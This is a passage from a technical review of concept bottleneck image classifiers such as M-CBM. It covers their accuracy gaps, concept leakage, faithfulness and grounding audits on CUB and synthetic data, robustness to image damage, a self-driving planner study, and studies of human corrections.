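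After training on each of seven datasets, MM-CBM was on average 3.94 points less accurate than a linear classifier on CLIP. The gap was 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 but 9.5 on CUB. Without training on the target dataset, the average gap to CLIP was 9.84 points, and on CUB MM-CBM was 36.3% accurate, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. Its general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts probably lacks many of the details that distinguish bird species. Without this training, the model also uses all the positive products instead of the top five, so its explanations can be far longer.

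Class information can leak into MM-CBM's concept scores in two ways. Part of the training loss rewards correct class predictions. The object detector also checks each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, and the main experiments treat all others as absent. The same labelling scheme let VLG-CBM identify birds from random phrases.

Shi and colleagues tested whether individual concept scores matter. Raising the scores of the concepts labelled as present increased accuracy on CUB from 76.46% to 83.16%, while raising the same number of scores with the labels shuffled reduced it to 53.54%. The scores therefore correspond to their labels. But if the labels for the test images came from class-specific lists as well, raising the scores of the labelled concepts also revealed the class.

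### Predicting from captions

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces concept scores with sentences. The multimodal model Qwen3-VL writes several descriptions of each image, usually five. A filter replaces class names and group terms such as "bird" with neutral words. A text classifier, RoBERTa, then predicts the class from each description, and the method averages the results.

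A CBM that classifies images through text reached 73.90% accuracy on ImageNet, 76.92% on CUB and 84.23% on a flower dataset, where several CBMs with access to image vectors exceed 94%. Cagliyan and colleagues compare these results with other CBMs but not with an ordinary classifier on Qwen3-VL's image features, so the accuracy lost by going through text is unknown.

They call the design leakage-free by construction, because the classifier receives only text and its training cannot influence the captions. This prevents the usual leakage, in which small differences between scores carry hidden information. But Qwen3-VL may recognise a shrike and describe what shrikes normally look like, including a mask that the photograph does not show. That description would stay in the caption even after the word "shrike" was removed.

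Readers can check a caption against the picture more easily than a list of numbers, but they lose the simple sum that connects concepts to the class. RoBERTa is a neural network that people cannot read, so the method finds which phrases mattered by deleting them one at a time and measuring how far the class score falls. Cagliyan and colleagues point out that because the pipeline replaces the original classifier, it cannot explain one already in use.

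### Where the gains come from

The designs obtain their accuracy from different sources, and some from more than one:

| Design | Gap to its own black-box model | Main source of accuracy beyond an ordinary CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | none, as reported | extra image information in the concept vectors |
| Side-channel models | often small | unnamed units |
| CBM-Suite | 5.7 points (ImageNet100, ResNet50) | training with a teacher |
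| PCBM-ReD | 0.4 points (11 datasets) | better concepts, and coefficients that preserve the image vector |
| CBM-zero | none, by construction | concept scores that retain all the activations |
| MM-CBM | 3.9 points (7 datasets) | class-driven training, possibly with leakage |
| Caption Bottleneck Models | not measured | free text instead of a fixed list |

The clearest evidence for better concepts comes from PCBM-ReD, where changing only the source of the concepts changed the accuracy. A better list can also have little effect. When Cagliyan and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with phrases from their captions, accuracy at NEC = 5 rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points on three datasets. However, this is a weak test because VLG-CBM's labelling makes the choice of words almost irrelevant.

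The best evidence that changes to training can narrow the accuracy gap comes from CBM-Suite, where distillation added two to three points of accuracy on ImageNet100 without changing the concepts. Nobody has shown how much of that gain would remain if the concept scores contained no leaked information.

The designs that match their black-box models most closely let the most information bypass the concepts. CEMs and side channels add capacity for this information, and CBM-zero never removes it. PCBM-ReD is the hardest to classify because the same coefficients serve as concept scores and reconstruct the image vector. Replacing its text vectors with those of random words, while keeping the same number of concepts per image, would show how much of its 86.97% accuracy depends on the concept names.

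## Whether a concept score tracks what its name says

A high score for "black mask across eyes" can mislead if the bird has no mask, or if it has one but the score comes from another part of the image. Concept faithfulness means that a concept score agrees with whether the named concept is present, and grounding means that the score depends on the image region where a person would look for the concept. If every masked bird in a dataset also has a hooked beak, a score based on the beak can be faithful on that dataset without being grounded, but it would fail on a masked bird whose beak is hidden behind a leaf.

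Leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept it names, is a separate problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained one CBM whose concept scores were right on every test image, yet a leakage measure showed that its final classifier still used extra information in them. Other models in the same experiment got many concepts wrong. When the researchers gave those models a fixed, correct rule for turning concepts into classes, leakage was zero by definition, but the concept scores were as wrong as before.

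Studies of faithfulness and grounding have so far tested CBMs other than M-CBM. Their mathematical results apply directly to M-CBM wherever it meets the assumptions, but their measurements apply only by analogy.

### Random directions as concepts

On CIFAR-100, CBMs with real concept lists are barely more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same pattern on CUB and CIFAR-10. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck.

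A classifier can undo a linear concept layer that has at least as many concepts as activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that it may need far fewer. Suppose the activations $a$ vary along only $m$ directions, so that $a = Uz$, where $z$ contains $m$ numbers. Let $P$ be a random matrix that produces $K$ concept scores. If $K \ge m$, the matrix $PU$ almost certainly has a left inverse $(PU)^{+}$, and

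$$a = U(PU)^{+}Pa$$

If 2,048 activations varied along 100 directions, 100 meaningless concepts, each a random direction, would be enough to recover all of them. Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. The number of random directions needed then grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations.

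This result also applies to M-CBM's linear concept layer, but M-CBM's classifier is linear too, and recovering activations from a curved surface may take a non-linear one. The CIFAR-100 comparison also matched the number of concepts in the model rather than the number used per class, so it doesn't show that random directions would do as well in explanations that use five concepts.

### Classifying by the correct rule

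To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know which concepts each image shows. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset with 36 classes in which each test image contains one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. After training each CBM as usual, they replaced its final classifier with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes. If the model's concept scores are faithful, this replacement should not reduce its accuracy.

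| Training of the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random (LF-CBM) | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP (LF-CBM) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 (LF-CBM) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
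| Labels from Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

VLG-CBM classified every image correctly with its trained classifier but almost none with the correct rule. Guessing would get about 3% right. The trained classifier could learn what each score actually measured. If the "red" score was high for squares, the classifier could use it as evidence for squares, but a person reading the explanation would take it to mean red.

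Plain concept accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness when most concepts are absent from most images. If the classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there must be at least ten concepts, and each image shows three of them. A model that always answered "absent" would then be right at least 70% of the time without ever identifying an object. VLG-CBM's concept accuracy of 85% is therefore easier to reconcile with the 4% figure than it seems.

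The 4% result shows that class accuracy can stay perfect even when the concept scores are nearly useless as measures of the concepts they name. It doesn't estimate how well VLG-CBM would do on birds, because Elements is an unusually hard test for Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs and often failed to detect coloured shapes on a white background.

The second row shows another source of error. Some CBMs learn concepts from a separate collection of images, and stripes in a fabric sample may produce different activations from stripes on a small square. To predict the damage without any concept labels for the target images, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart by their activations. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, they estimate the distance between the collections as

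$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never makes a mistake. The distance's correlation with the extra concept errors was more than 0.9 on Elements and more than 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden, a collection of images with labelled textures, parts and objects.

M-CBM avoids the most obvious version of this problem because it labels the dataset's own training images. However, it leaves out most borderline cases when selecting which images to label. Measuring the same distance between the labelled images and the rest would show how different the two groups are.

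### Why random labelling errors average out

Random labelling errors did little harm on Elements, while errors made by CLIP and DINOv3 did a lot. This difference comes from how a linear layer learns.

During training, each image changes a concept's weights by an amount proportional to the prediction error times the activations. Training settles where these changes cancel out on average. Let $\tilde c$ be the label the layer learned from, 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and let $c^*$ be the truth. The weights learned from $\tilde c$ are also the best weights for $c^*$ if

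$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde c - c^*)\,a\right] = 0$$

Labels meet this condition if they are perfect or if their errors are uncorrelated with the activations. Suppose the concept is "boat", one neuron has the value 1 for water and 0 otherwise, and the labelling model makes 20 mistakes in 200 photographs, all on water. If ten are false boats and ten are missed boats, they cancel out for this neuron. If all 20 are false boats, the average is $20/200 = 0.1$, and the layer learns to count water as evidence for a boat.

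Randomly flipped labels do not meet the condition exactly, because a concept that is present can only be mislabelled as absent. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the layer learns a probability of about 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent. These scores are less extreme, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two cases correctly.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how strongly each labelling model's errors correlated with the backbone's activations on Elements. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, while random flips showed no clear correlation. All three models also made systematic errors on the first 50 attributes of CUB, so synthetic images are not the only cause of such errors. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation but by far the worst result under the correct rule, so the correlation can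 show that errors are systematic but is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

These findings matter for any multimodal model that labels images, because its errors usually come from something in the picture. It may take a dark head for a mask, or a shadow for a blue-white veil. A good backbone also encodes these features, so the errors are likely to correlate with its activations. With more labels of the same kind, the layer would only learn the mistakes more precisely. Clearer questions or a better labelling model could reduce them.

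The condition applies directly to M-CBM, whose concept layer is linear and trains with the same kind of loss. How far GPT-4.1's labels violate it is unknown. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe a labelling method similar to M-CBM's, in which a multimodal language model answers a yes-or-no question about each concept, but they did not test this method. The existing comparison of GPT-4.1 with human labels on CUB covers only 25 images per attribute, and detecting a correlation of 0.15 with a single neuron would take about 170 images.

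Even GPT-4.1's random errors may not average out completely. The mathematics of averaging out assumes plenty of labels, but M-CBM has fewer labels per concept than weights on all three datasets, so its layer can partly fit the errors. More labels would reduce this.

### Where species accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues investigated how CBMs exceed the 37.5% species accuracy that CUB's per-image concept labels support. They examined whether information reaches the prediction without passing through the displayed concept scores, and whether those scores are based on the wrong evidence.

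Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept by a vector. One CEM identified 76.9% of the birds, while a linear classifier given only its displayed concept scores identified 69.7%. The gap suggests that the vectors contained some useful information missing from the scores. Most of the accuracy was still available from the scores, but these results don't show what the scores were based on.

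The concept accuracies of the CEM and an ordinary CBM suggest that both predict what is typical of the species, including attributes that the photograph doesn't show. Both matched about 95% of CUB's species-level labels, whereas a model that judged each photograph as the workers did would match only about 82%, or 84% counting only the labels the workers were sure of.

To find out where the class information enters, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that differed in how much of the 224-pixel-wide image each feature could cover. Each model compared every location in the image with a learned vector for each concept and used the best match as the concept score. The researchers trained the models on concept labels alone, then froze the scores and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

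| Area each feature can cover | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the model lost 29 points of species accuracy but only five points of concept accuracy. Much of the species information in the concept scores must therefore have come from outside the patch that best matched the concept. Training the 33-pixel model on concept and species labels together raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

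Some of the lost accuracy was legitimate, because a small patch can miss the shape of a wing or a pattern that extends over several parts of the body. The patch-based backbone also differs from an ordinary ResNet50 in ways other than the area it covers, and Saralajew and colleagues do not treat the drop as an exact measure of cause.

They point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support, but this match is weaker evidence than it seems. The 43% comes from training on species-level labels, which give each species a unique list of concepts, so a model that predicted those labels perfectly could identify every bird. With per-image labels, the same model reached only 25%. They acknowledge that the 37.5% is also uncertain because the per-image labels are noisy.

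M-CBM uses an ordinary ResNet whose features can each draw on most of the image, so its score for "white wingbars" could also depend on the head, the background or the bird's posture. By analogy, some of its accuracy on CUB probably comes from these other cues, but these experiments do not show how much.

The length of the activation vector may add class information in another way. A linear concept score, leaving out the constant, is

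$$w \cdot a = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the concept's weights and the activations. A long activation vector can therefore push many concept scores to extremes at once. In a standard CBM, the length of the vector and the number of concepts with extreme scores correlated at 0.575. Fixing the lengths of both vectors lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. M-CBM's raw scores have the same form, and normalisation doesn't remove the effect, because it uses the same mean and standard deviation for every image.

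### The head as a stand-in for wings and tails

The patch-based models also make grounding easy to check, because each score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues used CUB's marked part locations to test whether the patch for a wing concept was near the wing. They counted a hit if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the part, and compared models trained on the two kinds of concept label.

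| Part named in the concept | Hits, species-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail mostly from the head. All photographs of a species have the same labels, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts all its labels, and a bird's head is very distinctive. Per-image labels weakened this shortcut but did not remove it. The figures for tails and legs may be low partly because these parts are small.

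In this respect M-CBM's labels are better than the ones most CBMs use on CUB, because GPT-4.1 assigns them from the photographs without being given the species. The comparison suggests this should help, but GPT-4.1 may recognise a species and label its typical appearance instead of what the photograph shows. Most of M-CBM's bird concepts name a body part, so its developers could run a similar test using heat maps of the concept scores.

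### Blurring the evidence

A more general test is to remove the evidence for a concept from the image and see whether the concept's score falls. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that the concept names and, for comparison, blurred random areas and unrelated parts.

In the CEM, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. This drop was only 0.017 larger than when a random area was blurred, and 0.003 larger than when an unrelated part was blurred. Blurring the relevant part also changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A person comparing the explanations before and after would see almost nothing that explains the new prediction.

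Blurring the part that a concept names lowered the 33-pixel model's scores by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. The effect was again largest for head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for concepts naming other parts.

The two models used different backbones, image cropping and score scales, so Saralajew and colleagues advise against comparing the drops directly. A CEM's concept score is a probability, and a probability close to 1 may barely change even if the evidence for it weakens a lot. Blurring also leaves most colours in place, and many CUB attributes are colours. These points could explain part of the small drop, but not why blurring an unrelated part had nearly the same effect.

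The audit covered one dataset and did not test whether people's corrections still work when scores are poorly grounded. Saralajew and colleagues argue that corrections should work less well in that case. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the final classifier learns to use it as evidence of the species. A person who corrects the score after checking the beak then unintentionally changes the model's evidence about the species.

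### Grounding across more models and datasets

CBM-Bench, a benchmark by Alshami and colleagues, suggests that weak grounding is common. They made heat maps for the concept scores of six supervised CBMs and measured how much of each map fell inside the region people had marked for the concept. With Grad-CAM, the average share was 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. All the models predicted at least 95% of the concept labels correctly, except the Minimal CBM on CUB and Pascal-Part.

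The low percentages depend partly on the size of the parts and the choice of heat map. If a cat's ear takes up 5% of a picture, a map spread evenly over the whole picture would also score 5%. On CUB, a sharper method, Guided Grad-CAM, raised the averages to between 53% and 68%.

Another of the benchmark's tests, which doesn't depend on heat maps, uses synthetic pictures of birds that swap one attribute of a known species for a different one. The six models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which Alshami and colleagues report is below chance, and correctly marked the old one as absent 50% to 61% of the time. The models had probably memorised which attributes belong to which species. This fits the high concept accuracies on CUB's species-level labels.

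The benchmark also shows that preventing leakage doesn't fix grounding. Three of the models reduce each concept to present or absent before predicting the class. They had almost no leakage, but their heat maps were no better placed overall than those of the other three. Without leakage, they were also much less accurate on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. They reached 9% to 10% accuracy, compared with 71% to 75% for the models that leak. A classifier given the true concepts reached about 12%, so nearly all of the leaking models' accuracy above that level came from other information.

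DN-CBM, which also takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, is the method in the benchmark most similar to M-CBM. Its concepts have no human labels, so Alshami and colleagues instead checked whether the regions behind each concept looked alike across images. The similarity was low, especially on the two datasets with small parts. A second measure, based on whether the regions behind a concept fall into separate groups, suggested that most of the discovered concepts had a single visual meaning. An older measure based on language descriptions suggested the opposite. Alshami and colleagues trust the visual measure more because it agrees with earlier user studies.

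Units with several meanings are less of a problem in M-CBM because its concept scores come from a layer trained on labels, but those labels have to be correct.

### How many of the displayed concepts are correct

An explanation lists only some concepts, so a reader cares most about whether those are present. *Clarity* proposes a measure built around this question. Precision is the share of a model's active concepts that the image really shows, and sparsity is the share of all concepts that are inactive. The Clarity score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$, sparsity $S$ and class accuracy $A$:

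$$\mathrm{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{A}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so high accuracy cannot make up for wrong concepts. The main finding is that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. These results are for CUB:

| Model | Class accuracy | Precision | Sparsity | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human concept labels | 77.5% | 53.8% | 96.6% | 0.72 |
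| Concept scores from CLIP | 76.4% | 18.3% | 95.6% | 0.38 |
| LF-CBM | 70.1% | 16.9% | 96.2% | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 10.9% | 83.2% | 0.25 |

The first two models are almost equally accurate, but more than half of the first model's active concepts are correct, compared with fewer than a fifth of the second model's. In two example photographs, the human labels list 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes as present. The post-hoc CBM therefore hardly did better than choosing attributes at random, which would be right 9% to 10% of the time.

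The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. To calculate precision, the researchers replaced those methods' own concept lists with CUB's attributes, many of which CLIP can barely recognise. Errors in the human labels also lower every method's precision, because a correct concept counts as wrong if the person labelling the image missed it.

Fifty people also judged whether a model had classified an image correctly, seeing only the active concepts for the image and their contributions. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity score and at 0.94 with precision alone. The reported p-values imply that the comparison covered only eight models, too few to show that Clarity is better than precision alone. The test also didn't measure whether people's judgements were right.

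Nobody can yet calculate M-CBM's precision, because its concepts have no human labels. *Clarity* leaves the use of multimodal language models as concept detectors to future work. People could start by checking the top five concepts in a few hundred M-CBM explanations, which would take little effort and, for CUB, only some familiarity with birds.

### Training a model on the right region

Poor grounding may be avoidable at little cost in accuracy. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, trained a CBM called EA-CBM on images in which people had marked where each concept appears. The model scores a concept at every location in the image and averages the results, so its concept score is the average of a visible map. Three additional losses shape the map:

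- The features inside the marked region should match the named concept better than any other.
- The map should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Disturbing the region should lower the score more than disturbing another part of the same image.

A hit means that a 90 × 90 pixel window, centred on the strongest point of the concept's heat map, overlaps the marked region. On six datasets, EA-CBM's hit rate was 83% to 99.9%, 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points higher than the best of 12 other CBMs. EA-CBM still beat the other models on every dataset when only 5% of the training images had marked regions and concepts.

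Removing the three losses shows how little the usual measures say about grounding. These are the results on CUB:

| EA-CBM on CUB | Species accuracy | Concept prediction | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the region losses | 85.9% | 32.0% | 98.4% |
| Without them | 86.2% | 32.8% | 17.8% |

Two models with the same species accuracy and the same concept accuracy can thus rely on completely different parts of the bird. The concept column gives the mean average precision, which is 100% if every image with a concept scores higher than every image without it. Good grounding doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and at 32% the concept predictions are poor even when their location is almost always right, although noisy labels account for some of this.

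The hit rate is easy to score well on, since the window covers about 16% of the image and EA-CBM was trained on much the same task. Removing the marked region is a stricter test. It lowered the concept scores by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing other regions lowered them by at most 0.21. On some datasets, then, the scores still depended only weakly on the marked region.

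Yan and colleagues cite M-CBM but did not test it. M-CBM is meant to explain the original classifier, and it would no longer do so under their method, which retrains the last block of the backbone. When they froze that block, the concept scores were still well placed, with a hit rate of 95.5% on CUB, but species accuracy fell to 75.5%. M-CBM would also need marked regions showing where each named concept is. The highlights it shows to GPT-4.1 could not be used for this, because they mark what activated an SAE unit, which may not be where the named concept is.

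### Explanations of damaged images

All the tests above used clean or deliberately altered images, but everyday photographs may be blurred, noisy or badly compressed. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) applied ten kinds of damage to ImageNet and CUB images and compared the explanations before and after. It tested DCBM, which builds its concepts from groups of similar image crops, as well as LF-CBM and a post-hoc CBM.

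At the harshest of five levels of image damage, the top concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images, depending on the model, and in 89–100% of CUB images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70–75% to 27–35%. The CLIP activations for the clean and damaged versions of an image still had an average cosine similarity of 0.72.

The final classifier normalises each concept score by its usual spread, which can turn a small change into a large one. In one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's activation in DCBM from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The spread for that concept was only 0.00003, so its normalised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model predicted an egret. DCBM is an extreme case because its 2,048 concept activations must add up to 1, which makes them all tiny. Top concepts changed somewhat less often in the other two models, which do not have this constraint.

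The contrast between stable activations and unstable concepts may be less striking than it looks. Activations for different images can share a large component, which keeps their cosine similarity high but is removed when the scores are normalised. The top concept can also change harmlessly if the new one means nearly the same thing, which is likely in a list of more than 4,000. When the damage covers the bird's head, a faithful score for a head concept should fall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stability, not faithfulness.

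Some concepts were much more stable than others. Keeping only the most stable ones and retraining the final classifier improved accuracy on moderately damaged images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave no improvement.

M-CBM also normalises its concept scores and keeps its backbone frozen, so damaged images could reorder its explanations in the same way. But its ResNet backbones may react differently from CLIP, and it has far fewer concepts on CUB and ISIC2018. Running the test on M-CBM would require damaged copies of the test images but no new labels. The results would matter most for skin lesions, where hairs, glare and poor focus are common and a changed explanation could affect a diagnosis.

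## Whether people can use the explanations

M-CBM's explanations are short and most of its concept names sound plausible, but this doesn't show that people can use the explanations to catch the model's mistakes or make better decisions. De Santis and colleagues report no user study, so the evidence comes from people who used other concept-based models and from simulated corrections.

### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

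In September 2026, researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) in *Nature*. It converts a self-driving car's trained planner, the neural network that takes in data from cameras and laser sensors, summarises the surroundings and picks a path.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a concept layer inserted in the middle of the planner. The researchers trained the layer on 130 million labelled driving scenes to recognise concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The final stage of the planner must use these concepts to choose a path. The researchers designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. As in M-CBM, the concepts are part of the computation, but they come from a labelled dataset instead of the trained network.

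Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed from that of leading planners by less than 1%. This suggests that the conversion has little effect on performance, although it doesn't show that the converted planner picks the same paths as the original. Tomov, a Motional engineer who co-led the work, calls the explanations causally faithful because the concepts determine what the car does. This means that the output named "close to cyclist" affects the driving, but the output could still be wrong about the cyclist or carry other information, as leaky concept scores do in an image classifier.

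The researchers first tested the system in a real car with an experienced safety driver. On a private track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. The concept display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

In another test, the car correctly stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed a low value for the cyclist concept, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis found that the sensors had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to use that information. A backup braking system had stopped the car. The display gave the driver good reason to be suspicious, but finding the cause took further work.

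In online studies, larger groups predicted how the car would behave in situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. A second, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. Concept explanations improved people's predictions, including in surprising situations. MIT News calls the improvement significant, but neither it nor The Rundown reports its size. The tests covered a few scenarios and one type of planner, and drivers needed time to make sense of the concept probabilities.

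Predicting a car's behaviour is a different task from using an image classifier. A driver who expects the car to ignore a cyclist can brake, and can check for a cyclist by looking at the road. A dermatologist already has the model's diagnosis and needs to know whether it is right. Checking for a concept such as "blue-white veil" takes training. Each lesion is also new, whereas the car repeated the same odd stop until the driver could learn to expect it.

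### How a correction changes the prediction

Many CBMs also let people correct the concepts. Suppose a model tells two sparrow species apart with this score:

$$2 \times \text{striped chest} + 1 \times \text{white throat} - 1.5$$

Each concept is 1 if the model detects it and 0 if not. The model predicts a Savannah sparrow if the score is positive and a Le Conte's sparrow otherwise. For one photograph, it detects the white throat but misses the stripes, so the score is −0.5 and the prediction is Le Conte's. A person who notices the stripes sets that concept to 1. The final classifier recalculates the score as 1.5 and predicts a Savannah sparrow. The backbone does not run again, and the other concepts keep their values.

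Corrections are harder in M-CBM because its normalised scores have no fixed values for "present" and "absent". Setting a score to zero, as in the skin-lesion example, only removes the concept's contribution. To mark a concept as present, an interface could use the concept's average score across images that GPT-4.1 labelled "present".

### Simulated corrections

In most experiments, a computer makes the corrections using the true concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (June 2026) did this with pictures of fictional robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". The researchers set the rule that determines a robot's type from features such as foot shape, so they could compare models trained on the exact concepts in the rule with models trained on less suitable ones.

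The table shows accuracy when every correction is right. The results are for LF-CBM on the last three concept sets and the ordinary CBM on the others. An ordinary black-box network reached 88% accuracy.

| Concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Those people would list from the training images | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
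| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

When the CBM used the concepts in the true rule, a single correction made it more accurate than the black-box network. Corrections also helped when it used the concepts that people would list, but it remained less accurate than the black-box network. The training images contained only six of the ten foot shapes, so the list had no concept for the other four. Once every listed concept was correct, the CBM correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet.

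With the automated concept sets, giving the models correct information lowered their accuracy. To find out why, the researchers rounded each of the model's own concept scores to "present" or "absent". Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding didn't change which concepts the model judged to be present. The final classifier must therefore have relied on the finer detail in the scores, which any correction erases. The researchers found the same drop on two real datasets.

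The same problem could affect M-CBM, which also names and labels its concepts automatically. The drop may be smaller, because GPT-4.1 probably labels bird photographs better than CLIP labels fictional robots. The rounding test would be easy to repeat on M-CBM, since it needs neither users nor true concept labels. If replacing each score with a typical value for "present" or "absent" lowered accuracy sharply, corrections would probably do so too.

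People also make mistakes when they correct a model. The researchers simulated an expert who judges each concept correctly 80% of the time. With the concepts in the true rule, correcting one concept raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, but correcting all of them raised it only to 86.0%, probably because the extra corrections replaced many right scores with wrong ones. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered accuracy slightly, to 83.9% with one correction. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

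A model can also gain accuracy by becoming harder to correct, as happened with the robots' knees. The CBM detected knees no better than chance. When the researchers forced the final classifier to ignore them, accuracy before corrections rose, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about eight points to one or two. M-CBM's sparsity penalty could have a similar effect. If the backbone detects a concept poorly, the penalty may remove that concept from the classifier, even though a person could have supplied the right answer.

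A second benchmark in the same paper tested whether corrections save work. Models had to decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid and pass uncertain ones to a person, while keeping 99% accuracy on the rest. The CBM handled 79.8% of the boards without help, compared with 2.6% for the black-box network. When a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board, such as whether row five contained every digit, the CBM's share rose to 84.0%. Sudoku suits a CBM unusually well, because a board is valid exactly when all 27 concepts are true.

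### Why correcting only some concepts can do harm

A person is unlikely to check all of M-CBM's 278 bird concepts, and correcting only a few can make a right prediction wrong. For example, a shrike's mask score may be too low and its wingbar score too high, so that the errors cancel out. Correcting only the wingbar score lowers the shrike's class score, and the model may choose another species. Correcting the mask score as well would restore the right prediction. This can happen in any CBM with a linear final classifier, including M-CBM.

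Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_S$ is the model's average loss after the corrections and $R_\varnothing$ is its average loss before any. A positive value means that the corrections made the predictions worse.

They first simulated tasks with five known concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones. With only five concepts to correct, they could test all 120 possible orders of correction. In hybrid CBMs without special training, predictions were at some point worse than at the start in 84% of the orders.

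Their remedy penalises every correction that increases the loss. If $\ell_S$ is the loss on one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct, the penalty is the average of

$$\max\left(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\right)$$

over random images and correction orders. On CUB, adding this penalty reduced the average harm at the worst point by 92.6%, to 0.0004. The concept predictions were slightly worse than in a hybrid trained without any special loss for corrections, with a mean squared error of 0.1461 compared with 0.1410.

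Even a complete concept list would not remove the problem. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one of several related concepts can create a combination that was absent from the classifier's training data. M-CBM's bird concepts overlap a lot, so a person might, for example, correct "gray body with white underparts" but overlook "light gray body, black wings". Training M-CBM with the penalty would be difficult because the penalty requires labels for many concepts in the same image, and M-CBM labels each image for only a small share of its concepts.

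### Lay users with a bird classifier

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs with 705 lay participants. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and classified eight of the ten items correctly.

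Participants worked either alone or with one of three kinds of support:

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concept explanations than without help in both studies, but they did not do significantly better than people who received only the predicted class. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the prediction itself.

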